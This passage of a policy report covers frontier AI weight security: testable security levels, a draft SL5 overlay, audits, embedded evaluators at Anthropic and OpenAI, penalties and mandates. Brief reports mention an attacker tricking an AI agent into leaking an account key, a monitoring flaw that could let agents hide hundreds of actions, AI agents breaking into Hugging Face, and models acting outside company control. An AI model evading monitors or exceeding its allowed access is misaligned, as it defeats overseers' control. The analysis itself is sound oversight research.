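| Test | An assessor with administrator access inside the boundary tries for 24 hours to send out a 2-terabyte dummy file through all connections at once |

At the limit of 3.2 kilobytes per second, no more than about 275 megabytes should get out in 24 hours. If a gigabyte arrives, Arden fails. Arden also fails if the assessor finds a cable that is not on the list or manages to raise the limit from a keyboard. Two assessors who ran this test would very probably agree on the result.

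The result is a mixed rule that prescribes a hardware limit and sets an outcome, the share of the weights that can leave in a year, but lets Arden choose the equipment. It covers only weights sent over the connections, not those an employee carries out on a storage device.

Turning a few sentences of the benchmark into testable requirements has taken a page of definitions. Mitch and colleagues count 126 measures in SL2 to SL4, so converting them all would take a great deal of work. A government could start with the measures it thinks matter most against the attackers it fears.

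### The draft standard for SL5

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart and colleagues, version 0.1, March 2026) is the most developed attempt to write a whole security level as testable requirements. It covers the top level, which is the hardest, and is written as changes to NIST SP 800-53, the large catalogue of security controls from which FedRAMP's requirements come. Many controls in the catalogue contain blanks. One, for example, requires an organisation to test its defences at a frequency it chooses. The standard is an overlay, which is a set of instructions for filling in these blanks, with extra guidance.

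With an overlay, the many high-security organisations that already use the catalogue would not have to start again, and assessors who know it would already understand most of the vocabulary. The draft prints NIST's text first and the additions underneath, so readers can see at once what SL5 adds.

The draft first describes the attackers and outlines the defences. It then sets requirements for buildings, which have no direct equivalent in the catalogue, and goes through ten families of controls, from access control to supply chains. The draft centres on "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas that hold the weights inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world.

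#### Two sample controls

Control SC-7(10) addresses the same problem as the Arden example. NIST requires an organisation to prevent information from leaving without permission and to run tests at an interval it chooses. Thiergart and colleagues add a physical cap on the data leaving each enclave, strict enough to make theft of the weights infeasible "within acceptable time scales". They suggest ways to work within the cap, such as analysing results inside the enclave and sending out only the conclusions. But they leave the testing interval blank and give no figure for the cap, listing the right threshold as an open question. The draft is therefore no easier to audit here than the benchmark.

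Control SC-29 is much more precise. NIST's text calls for a diverse set of technologies for components that the organisation names. The draft names the encryption devices on the links between a developer's sites, and requires each link to have at least two in series, from different manufacturers. Another control requires each device to hold a certificate at level 3 or above of a federal standard for encryption equipment. An assessor can count the devices, read the makers' names and look up the certificates.

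This control also gives a concrete meaning to independent layers. If one manufacturer's device has a hidden flaw, the other manufacturer's device should still protect the data. But two manufacturers might use the same chip or software, so a stricter version would compare components as well as manufacturers.

#### The deadline and the open questions

Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding they need it. They are thinking mainly of companies close to automating their own AI research. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be one or two years from building its successor by itself. If these forecasts are right, developers could need SL5 before they are able to activate it. The SL5 Task Force, which produced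 the draft, thinks this is likely unless companies change course.

Much of the delay comes from hardware. The draft requires AI chips that protect the weights even if an intruder controls the rest of the computer. Thiergart and colleagues note that the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the computer's main processor, and that commercial chip makers do not plan for physical attacks. New security features take years to design, so a developer has to press its suppliers for them long before it needs the chips.

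Three of the open questions could change the whole design. One is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. A company can interview referees and monitor employees, but it cannot grant a security clearance. State privacy laws, such as those the draft mentions in California and Illinois, may also limit this monitoring.

The draft requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate area until they have screened it for poisoned data, which attackers plant to corrupt a model. It acknowledges that the best current screening methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. An assessor could therefore confirm that developers screened the data, but not that the screening worked.

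The third question is whether any long-distance link can withstand attacks by the most capable states. The draft bars direct network connections between enclaves, so large transfers have to travel on encrypted storage devices. This might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that data centres could exchange results once a day by physical delivery for some forms of training.

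They are also unsure how much to trust a company's own certificate. Under the draft, the developer's chief security officer approves its secure buildings, whereas government officials approve rooms that hold classified intelligence.

### Controls that still lack a standard

A rule-writer who wants to avoid inventing every definition can borrow from existing standards. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures in SL2 to SL4 with five documents: NIST SP 800-53, the international catalogue ISO/IEC 27002, the payment card standard, a set of federal cybersecurity goals, and the NSA's guidance on deploying AI securely. They published a selection of the most critical measures for which they found no explicit standard:

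- monitoring how people and programs interact with the weights
- newer hardware protections such as confidential computing
- detecting outputs that result from an attack, and altering outputs slightly to frustrate model extraction
- continually checking every device with access for signs of compromise
- high-quality decoy systems, and monitoring tools that most employees cannot see
- repeated attempts, by software and by people, to smuggle the weights out
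- vetting investors and deciding which details of the security system are secret
- putting the prevention of leaks ahead of other company goals
- four independent security layers

Some of these gaps exist because the technology is young. Confidential computing is available on some AI chips, but in 2025 nobody had used it at the scale of frontier training. Mitch and colleagues expected the largest data centres to contain millions of chips within a few years. They recommend publicly funded trials, and prototypes of secure hardware that could hold a model's weights. Data limits also need trials, because experts do not yet agree on the best way to build them. Temporary guidelines could help developers in the meantime.

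More research will not make every requirement testable. For example, no experiment can measure whether a company puts leak prevention ahead of its other goals. A regulator can only look for signs, such as a product launch the company postponed because its security was not ready. Such requirements may work better as interview questions than as pass-or-fail items.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' scale for research ideas would be harder still to convert into testable requirements, because much of it concerns people's habits. An assessor could count how many people know every part of a secret training method, but would have difficulty proving that nobody had mentioned it outside work.

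### Standards in preparation

Mitch and colleagues found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft between them drew on RAND's levels, NIST SP 800-53, the NSA's guidance, a common audit scheme for service companies, and ISO/IEC 42001. In March 2025 Anthropic urged the US government to write technical standards for AI security, especially confidential computing. A company has some reason to want such standards, because if its rivals must also meet them, it can spend more on security with less fear of falling behind.

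A certificate can mislead readers about a company's security level. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and reviews. It is not tied to any class of attacker, so a company could hold the certificate at SL1 or at SL4.

NIST is the most likely source of a detailed American standard. In August 2025 it proposed a series of overlays on SP 800-53 for AI systems, including one for AI developers. These would use the same method as the SL5 draft, but with the backing of a government body whose catalogue contractors already follow. To define a security level this way, NIST would have to choose which attackers a developer should stop, a choice that an overlay can leave to the developer.

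In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI systems but not on the security duties of model developers, so those developers rely on the Code of Practice.

Industry is also writing open standards and good practices through the Coalition for Secure AI, which began in 2024 and includes Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Its members know their own systems better than officials do, but they may avoid requirements they would find expensive. The electricity industry gives some reason for caution, since a 2019 review found that security standards written by the industry's own body did not fully cover the good practices recommended by a leading standards organisation.

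NIST normally publishes drafts, collects comments and looks for consensus, which can take longer than a generation of AI models. In 2025 it began a pilot project, "Zero Drafts", to produce early versions of AI standards more quickly. Mitch and colleagues warn that a hurried draft may leave out important views or lock in a method before anyone knows whether it is the best one. For example, if a standard had limited outgoing data to 100 kilobytes per second, based on the calculation that stealing a model would take 231 days, a company could comply fully and still lose a compressed copy of its model in 23 days.

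## Checking compliance: audits, tests and penalties

A requirement with exact numbers can still go unmet for years if nobody checks. Suppose a government tells Arden, the imaginary developer with 900 employees, that no more than 100 people may run their own code on the weights of Arden-3. The table lists five kinds of evidence about whether Arden meets that limit, roughly from weakest to strongest, with an example of what each might reveal.

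| Evidence | What the assessor does | What might come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | reads a statement signed by Arden's head of security | Arden puts the number at 96 |
| Documents | compares the access policy with a list of accounts | the list has 96 names but is four months old |
| Interviews and site visits | talks to engineers and looks at the live system | a team of 12 shares one account |
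| Continuous monitoring | receives a daily count from the access system | 160 people had access for two weeks before a product launch |
| Simulated attack | starts from an ordinary employee's login | the login reaches a forgotten copy of the weights, so the real number is nearer 900 |

An attestation is weak evidence, but it makes a named person accountable, and a false one can be fraud. Interviews sometimes reveal more than any other method, because an engineer can mention an undocumented problem that no tester thought to look for.

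Attestations, documents, visits and monitoring can all support a measures claim, but only a simulated attack bears directly on an outcome claim.

### What signatures and paperwork have missed

American defence contractors provide the best-known test of attestation. Companies that hold controlled unclassified information had to apply the requirements of NIST SP 800-171 by the end of 2017, and for some time the government largely relied on their own assurances that they had. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general examined nine contractors and found deficiencies at all of them. Contractors had failed to use multifactor authentication, enforce strong passwords or repair known vulnerabilities. The Pentagon's contracting offices had no process for checking a company's systems before awarding a contract.

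Nine companies are too few to estimate a failure rate for an industry of many thousands, but the missing measures were basic. Some companies that had agreed to meet 110 requirements lacked one of them, multifactor authentication, which RAND's benchmark introduces at SL1, the level for defending against amateurs.

Assessors can find compliance failures by reviewing documents, as they did in US health care. In 2016 and 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services audited 166 health care organisations, such as providers and insurers, and 41 of their business partners. The law requires each of them to analyse the risks to its electronic patient records. Only 14 percent of the health care organisations and 17 percent of the partners had substantially done so.

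The department ran these as desk audits, judging organisations by the documents they submitted. Such audits can reveal that an analysis is missing, but they are a poor way to find out whether the defences work. In 2024 the department's inspector general criticised the audits for covering only 8 of 180 requirements, none of which concerned physical or technical safeguards. A hospital could therefore have passed without anyone checking whether outsiders could physically reach its servers.

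An audit of a frontier developer could go wrong in the same way. An assessor with little time might stop at Arden's written analysis of which attackers it expects, because that document is easy to request and read.

### What scanners and alarms have missed

Automated checks cost less than visits and can run all year. Online shops that take payment cards commonly have to pass regular scans by approved companies. In 2019 the computer scientists Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested six such scanners on a shop website they had built with 35 vulnerabilities they could switch on and off. None of the six fully followed the card industry's scanning rules, and some certified versions of the shop that still had major flaws. The researchers then checked 1,203 real shopping sites with a simple tool of their own and found that 86 percent had at least one violation that should have made them non-compliant.

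The shop hires the scanner and wants to pass. A scanning company that found more problems than its rivals might well lose business, so neither side has much reason to demand a stricter scan.

Continuous monitoring can fail for a different reason, because staff may overlook warning signs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that in March an attacker found a server that a researcher had set up outside METR's infrastructure and tricked the AI agent running on it into revealing a key to METR's account with a model developer (METR, 2026). Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model access. METR's staff were used to very high usage and odd error messages, and their dashboard left out some of the relevant requests. The developer had given METR the credits free, so there was no spending limit and no bill to alert staff.

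The stolen key opened only public models. But a frontier developer would face a similar difficulty, because it moves so much data every day that a thief copying weights slowly may look like a researcher at work. An assessor checking whether Arden's monitoring works should therefore do more than confirm that it is switched on. The assessor can send out a dummy file without warning and time how long the security team takes to call.

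### When a simulated attack fails

If ten testers reach the weights in six weeks, a state certainly could too, so the outcome claim for SL4 is false. The assessor learns much less if the testers fail.

One reason is the difference in effort. Ten testers working for six weeks put in 60 person-weeks. That is about 1 percent of the 5,200 person-weeks in an OC4 operation, which has 100 people and a year, and less than a tenth of 1 percent of the 104,000 in an OC5 operation, which has 1,000 people and two years. Giving testers inside access at the start makes up part of the difference.

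Hired testers can't legally copy every attack a state could make. RAND identified eight attack vectors that states can use but weaker attackers can't. A hired team could try perhaps four of them: reading a machine's physical emissions, reconstructing weights from a model's answers, slipping past guards, and opening protected hardware. The team can't mount an armed raid, threaten the company's whole business, plant a backdoor in another firm's product, or wait three years for a spy to be promoted.

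A test also covers only a few of the ways an attacker could get in. Suppose Arden has a serious weakness on exactly one of RAND's 38 vectors, and the testers try six at random and always find a weakness on a vector they try. They will miss it 32 times out of 38, or 84 percent of the time. If an assessor began by thinking such a weakness was as likely as not, a test that finds nothing should leave them only 54 percent confident that there is none. If the testers had covered 30 vectors, the same result would justify 83 percent confidence. Real testers overlook things, so both figures are too high.

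Ten professionals working for six weeks put in far more effort than the lone attacker SL2 is meant to stop, so a failed attack by them is considerably stronger evidence of adequate security than it would be at a higher level.

Two changes would make tests more informative at SL4 and SL5. Developers can rely more on the test for independent layers, in which testers start with full control of one layer. This doesn't show whether a state could break that layer, but testers don't have to imitate a state to run the test. Governments could also lend developers their own hackers. Mitch and colleagues include independent government penetration testing in their model of a mandatory regime for AI developers, and suggest wider access to government testers even if the regime is voluntary. An agency's team would resemble an OC4 attacker more closely than any company's. But an intelligence agency probably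 wouldn't use its best techniques where a private firm could watch and learn them.

Deep access can matter more than the number of auditors. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two had access to internal code and documentation. They found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws in its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the repairs.

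### A proposal for frontier audits

None of these kinds of evidence is enough alone. The most detailed plan for combining them in AI is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026). It proposes that outsiders with deep access to confidential information verify a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The plan concerns developers whose closed models are no more than about a year behind the best. Some contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the proposal as well as relevant experience.

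The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security failures, and harms that emerge from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Information security failures include theft of model weights, research ideas and customer data, as well as sabotage of models. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because a model that is safe in testing can still be stored on a poorly secured server.

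Brundage and colleagues judge that information security is fully within the scope of company policies, the California and New York laws and the EU's Code of Practice, which is not true of every risk on the list. Auditors would therefore have standards to check companies against. But a company that followed its own weak security policy would do badly only when compared with industry best practice.

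#### Levels of assurance

The proposal has its own scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which rates how much confidence an audit justifies by how far the auditors had to trust the company.

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
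- AAL-2 involves more confidential material, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take still less on trust. At AAL-4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

These assurance levels are easily confused with security levels. An AAL-2 audit might establish quite firmly that Arden is at SL1, while an AAL-1 audit might find, on weak evidence, that a rival is at SL4. A law requiring an audit of SL3 would therefore also have to specify the assurance level. Until AAL-4 audits are feasible, a clean report also rests partly on the assumption that the company isn't hiding anything elaborate, such as a second copy of the weights in a building the auditors don't know about.

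#### Access and expiry

For higher levels of assurance, auditors would need to interview staff and examine model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records. Developers could show some material to only some of the auditors, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI tool might summarise documents too sensitive for any outsider to read, though the auditors would then have to trust the tool.

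Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. Periodic in-depth reviews would cover matters that change slowly, such as governance. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated checks would monitor whatever changes daily. A verdict on Arden's weight security would lapse on the day Arden opened a new data centre, whereas an annual certificate would remain valid until its renewal date.

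Compliance checks for AI developers draw partly on lessons from other industries. Penetration testing, in which hired hackers attack a system, has shown that creative attackers combine small weaknesses that a checklist treats separately. Financial auditing shows that outsiders can review very sensitive records, but auditors also failed to expose wrongdoing at Enron and Wirecard before both companies collapsed in scandal.

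### Who is inside the companies now

By late 2026, outsiders already had more access than the January proposal described as normal. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic had promised this in September, and had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

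Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. The team is kept separate even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Someone checking weight security would lose little by not seeing the architecture, since access logs and network diagrams matter far more.

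Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. By contrast, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

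How far METR will look into the protection of weights is less certain. Under Anthropic's September pledge, embedded evaluators are to verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments", and the ASL-3 security standard is such a commitment. METR could presumably also report a security lapse it came across. But its staff specialise in testing what models can do, and judging whether criminals could break in takes different skills.

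#### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI followed with four assessors of its own, which it named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it studies | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | sets its own priorities within that run; a second study awaits agreement on scope |
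| Transluce | the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | six weeks from early December; no published results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | the inner workings of models during training | reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

None of the four is studying whether somebody could steal the weights. METR's proposed second study comes closest, because it would examine the systems that monitor AI agents, and an agent inside the network might try to copy a model out. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* adds that none of the assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is the most important omission for a regulator interested in security levels.

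In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access "is not comparable". OpenAI approves the participating Transluce staff and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined. OpenAI may ask for redactions of non-public information, but the full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

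These rights improve on those in the summer pilot. After that pilot, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

Conversations with staff remain the weakest part of the arrangement. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with an employee who isn't on an approved list, and no assessor can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI, ostensibly over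 how they shared information with outside collaborators, argue that such terms make it easy to hide things. Even if the dismissals were justified, they may make current staff hesitate to tell an assessor about a security gap.

### Too few assessors, too close to the companies

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But a bank examiner represents a regulator, and the bank can't remove the examiner. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too closely tied to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have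 to withdraw from an audit.

Evaluators can also depend financially on the companies they assess without charging a fee. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, and a developer had donated the credits stolen from METR in March. An evaluator that offends a company may lose the access it needs to do its work. Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose financial ties and observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and industry. They also want standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a public body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The model for that body is the board that has overseen the auditors of American listed companies since the Enron scandal.

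Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department and let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result (*Anthropic предложила запретить властям США блокировать ИИ-модели без решения суда*, 2026). Evaluators would still have a reason to be lenient, because lenient firms are more likely to be hired again. Critics pointed out that the draft set no uniform licensing standards for evaluators, and Anthropic then promised measures to stop developers from choosing the least strict evaluator (*Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов*, 2026).

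Strict rules on independence would shrink a pool of assessors that is already small. METR alone supplies staff to both Anthropic and OpenAI. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents had six days on site in total, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers.

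The Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds, so a team of six at each would take only 90 people. Finding 90 qualified people would be harder, because an SL4 assessor should understand how states break into networks, how AI data centres work and how to run an audit. Most people with the first skill work for governments or security firms, and developers can pay the rest more than a nonprofit can. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia, which would let an AI evaluator borrow testers from a security company for a few weeks.

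### Reports that help thieves

Anyone who holds an audit report ranking the ways to break into a company becomes a target, as would a government that holds a file of developers' answers. In May 2026, METR learned that hackers were systematically probing its systems, with AI agents doing much of the work. They were apparently looking for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. During the same weeks, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database that, also by mistake, contained some confidential data from models with restricted access. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes the attackers never got in, but it shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated, and it has since hired a security lead.

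METR's files at the time held information about models. A detailed account of how to defeat Arden's SL4 protections would be a greater prize.

It is safer to limit the spread of what the assessor learns. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, the reviewers worked on company devices that never left the premises. Arden could likewise keep the full findings in its own building and have a regulator's staff read them there. A published summary could name the assessor, state how much access it had and describe each flaw once Arden had repaired it. The rule would need a deadline for repairs, or a company could keep an embarrassing finding secret by never fixing the problem.

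### Penalties

Mitch and colleagues sketch three compliance regimes for AI developers that respond to violations in similar ways. All three start with a plan for correcting the fault. A regime based on legislation adds penalties that increase with the seriousness of the offence and the power to suspend operations. One based on government purchasing can withdraw a company's authorisation, and an industry scheme can cancel its certificate.

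| Penalty | What it might mean for Arden | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Correction plan | 60 days to cut access from 130 people to 100 | costs Arden nothing for the months it was over the limit |
| Fine | a sum that doubles with each repeated failure | may be cheaper than complying |
| Suspension or loss of authorisation | federal agencies stop using Arden-3 | hurts customers who did nothing wrong |
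| Publicity | the regulator announces that Arden has missed its level | tells thieves where to look |

A fine deters a company only if it is large enough, given the chance of being caught, to outweigh what the company saves by not complying. Suppose SL4 would cost Arden $100 million a year, and a regulator has a one-in-five chance each year of noticing that Arden hasn't paid for it. On money alone, the fine would have to exceed $500 million. The maximum fines under the state laws are far below that, though a company also has to consider its reputation and contracts. More frequent inspections can achieve as much as higher fines. If they raised the chance of detection to four in five, a fine just over $125 million would be enough.

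Regulators seldom use their harshest powers. By late 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services had received more than 370,000 complaints under the health privacy rules in two decades, and had reached a financial settlement or imposed a penalty in about 150 cases. Many of the complaints fell outside the law, and the department resolved many others by getting the organisation to correct its practice. Correction is often the sensible choice, because a fine leaves a hospital with less money for security.

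Governments have further reasons to hold back from penalizing frontier developers. Suspending a widely used model would disrupt many businesses at once, as well as the government itself if it relies on the model. Vague requirements also make a penalty hard to defend in court. Anthropic's leaked draft would have required the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The department would have had to show a foreseeable and immediate danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from biological weapons, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Poor protection of weights wouldn't meet that test unless the government could already show what a thief would do with them. After criticism, Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds.

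Regulators find it easier to act after visible harm. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over incidents in which its models acted outside the company's control. The attorney general counted 80 such incidents. A theft of model weights may be less visible, and no penalty can bring the weights back. To prevent a theft, a regulator has to act on missing security measures before anyone is harmed, when a severe penalty seems least justified. A correction plan with a short deadline, and an automatic suspension if the company misses it, would save the regulator from having to justify a severe penalty from scratch each time.

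## Whether governments should make security levels mandatory

No government yet requires a private AI developer to reach a named security level. The EU comes closest, because its AI Act demands "adequate" protection and its voluntary code describes attackers of about OC3 strength. The argument for writing a level into law has four steps:

1. The theft of a model harms people outside the company, so companies spend too little on preventing it.
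2. Security levels can match a model's protection to the danger of losing it.
3. A regulator can write the levels as rules and enforce them.
4. The thefts that the rules prevent would cost more than the rules do.

A person can accept all four steps for one kind of model and reject one of them for another.

### Whether companies spend too little

Suppose the theft of Arden-3 would cost Arden $200 million in lost business and cost everyone else $2 billion. Moving from SL3 to SL4 would cut the yearly chance of theft from 10 percent to 5 percent and cost $100 million a year. Arden would avoid an expected loss of only $10 million a year, so it has no financial reason to pay. The expected saving for Arden and everyone else combined is $110 million a year, so the spending is worthwhile overall. These figures are invented, but a similar gap appears whenever outsiders bear most of the damage.

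Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that hides a backdoor in a model and saves it for a war, which doesn't hurt the developer's profits in peacetime. A company that invests heavily in security can also fall behind rivals that don't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likewise wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive AI companies into a race to the bottom.

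Opponents reply that developers already have good reasons to protect their most valuable property, and the money and expertise to do it. Anthropic's conduct gives this argument some support. Although no law required it, the company delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. It did so partly to strengthen the security of the weights, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

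Anthropic told investors in its share-sale prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A company that voluntarily accepts slower progress can stop doing so when competition gets harder. Its rivals can also keep releasing models, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders know both the original date and the new one only from Anthropic, which also decides when the work is finished.

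A government could instead make companies liable for the damage done with models stolen from them. That would give Arden a reason to pay for SL4 without a rule requiring it. But the victims might never learn that an attacker had used a stolen model, and the damage could exceed the company's assets. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei's view that liability should remain in force alongside regulation, and that neither is enough alone.

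### Whether levels match protection to danger

A law that uses security levels can require SL4 for a model that a foreign intelligence service would want to steal and SL2 for an ordinary one. A single standard for all AI companies would be either too expensive for the ordinary model or too weak to protect the other.

Open-weight models weaken this argument. AISI found in July 2026 that they were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability. A thief who waits that long can get a similar model for free, so Arden's $100 million a year would buy only a few months of secrecy for each model.

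Those months can still be valuable. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Rosen and Covino argue that limiting access this way gives defenders an advantage if they also receive information quickly enough to repair flaws. A criminal group that had stolen the weights during that period could have looked for the same flaws.

Governments that make a security level mandatory should let the requirement lapse for a model once an equally capable one is free to download, as the EU's Code of Practice does. The savings for a developer would be limited, because it will usually have a newer model in the same data centre, looked after by the same staff, and will still need a building and a security team at the higher level.

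A law also has to identify dangerous models before someone can steal them, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Belfield therefore defends thresholds based on computing power, which a company knows before training starts. Such a threshold is a rough guide to danger, and it goes out of date as companies train larger models.

### Whether a regulator could write and enforce the rules

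Most measures in RAND's benchmarks still need to be worded so that they can be tested, and experts disagree about what SL4 and SL5 require. A law passed now could therefore make companies spend heavily on measures that later prove unnecessary. Mitch and colleagues also warn that officials may lack the expertise to regulate such a fast-moving technology.

Legislatures have good reason to treat the levels differently. Experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2, and their disputes over SL3 concerned details, so a legislature could require those measures fairly soon. At SL4, it could set the required result, ask each developer for a plan to achieve it, and have officials review the plan. At SL5, which no company can reach yet, it could require only preparations, such as reserving suitable buildings and ordering hardware with long delivery times. Developers would probably challenge some of the SL4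 reviews, and the regulator would sometimes be wrong, but without review each company would settle the same disagreements in its own favour.

Another objection is that companies will complete the checklist and stop thinking about security. Mitch and colleagues think this is more likely under government rules than under rules the industry helped write. thezvi has a related worry about paperwork. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's law separate from its own safety policy, which suggests that a company can give a regulator one document and follow another. Simulated attacks partly address this problem because they test a company's defences, not its paperwork. A checklist does some good at a company that lacks basic protections, as several defence contractors did in 2019. It does more harm at a company with an excellent security team, which may have to neglect an unlisted weakness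 to finish the work on the list.

Enforcement depends on how many companies the law covers. American health privacy rules apply to more than a million organisations. Between 2010 and 2023 the number of investigators fell by 30 percent, at one point to 60, which left more than 16,000 organisations for each investigator. If 60 investigators supervised 15 frontier developers, there would be four for each developer.

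### Whether the benefits exceed the costs

The case for making Arden buy SL4 depended on an invented figure of $2 billion for the harm to outsiders. If the harm were $1 billion, the expected saving would be $60 million a year, and a rule that cost $100 million would do more harm than good. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the damage from a stolen model or of how much each level reduces the chance of theft. Mitch and colleagues note that, unlike the nuclear industry, AI has few precedents showing how a company's security failure could seriously harm society.

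Whether governments should make security levels mandatory seems to depend largely on how dangerous policymakers expect frontier AI to become. A government that waits for a theft before acting would be better informed, but it couldn't undo the theft. The argument for acting earlier is strong for models that could help someone kill thousands of people, but weak for a model whose theft would mainly help a competitor.

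#### Slower research and foreign rivals

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, argues that regulation would let China win. In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for a federal body that would test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

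Such queues have formed at FedRAMP, which has struggled to keep up with applications from cloud companies, and some agencies used unapproved services while they waited. However, a rule about protecting weights doesn't need a test before every release. An assessor can inspect Arden's data centre once and return when something important changes. The rule would delay research if it stopped Arden from training a new model until the data centre had reached SL4.

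The harm from a delay has to be compared with the harm from a theft. Rosen and Covino put China's AI roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier. A six-week delay uses up a little under a fifth of that lead, whereas a theft could erase the lead for the stolen model. On this measure alone, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft by nearly 20 percentage points. The required reduction is probably larger, because a stolen model doesn't give the thief the chips, data and staff to build the next one. A company that paused for six weeks before every model would also face the delay repeatedly. So the threat from China is a reason for better security as well as for speed, and a sensible mandate would give companies time to prepare before the deadline.

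#### Small firms

Sacks also accuses large laboratories of seeking rules that only they can afford to follow. He argues that companies with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs, but the makers of many small custom models can't. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, quotes him on this point.

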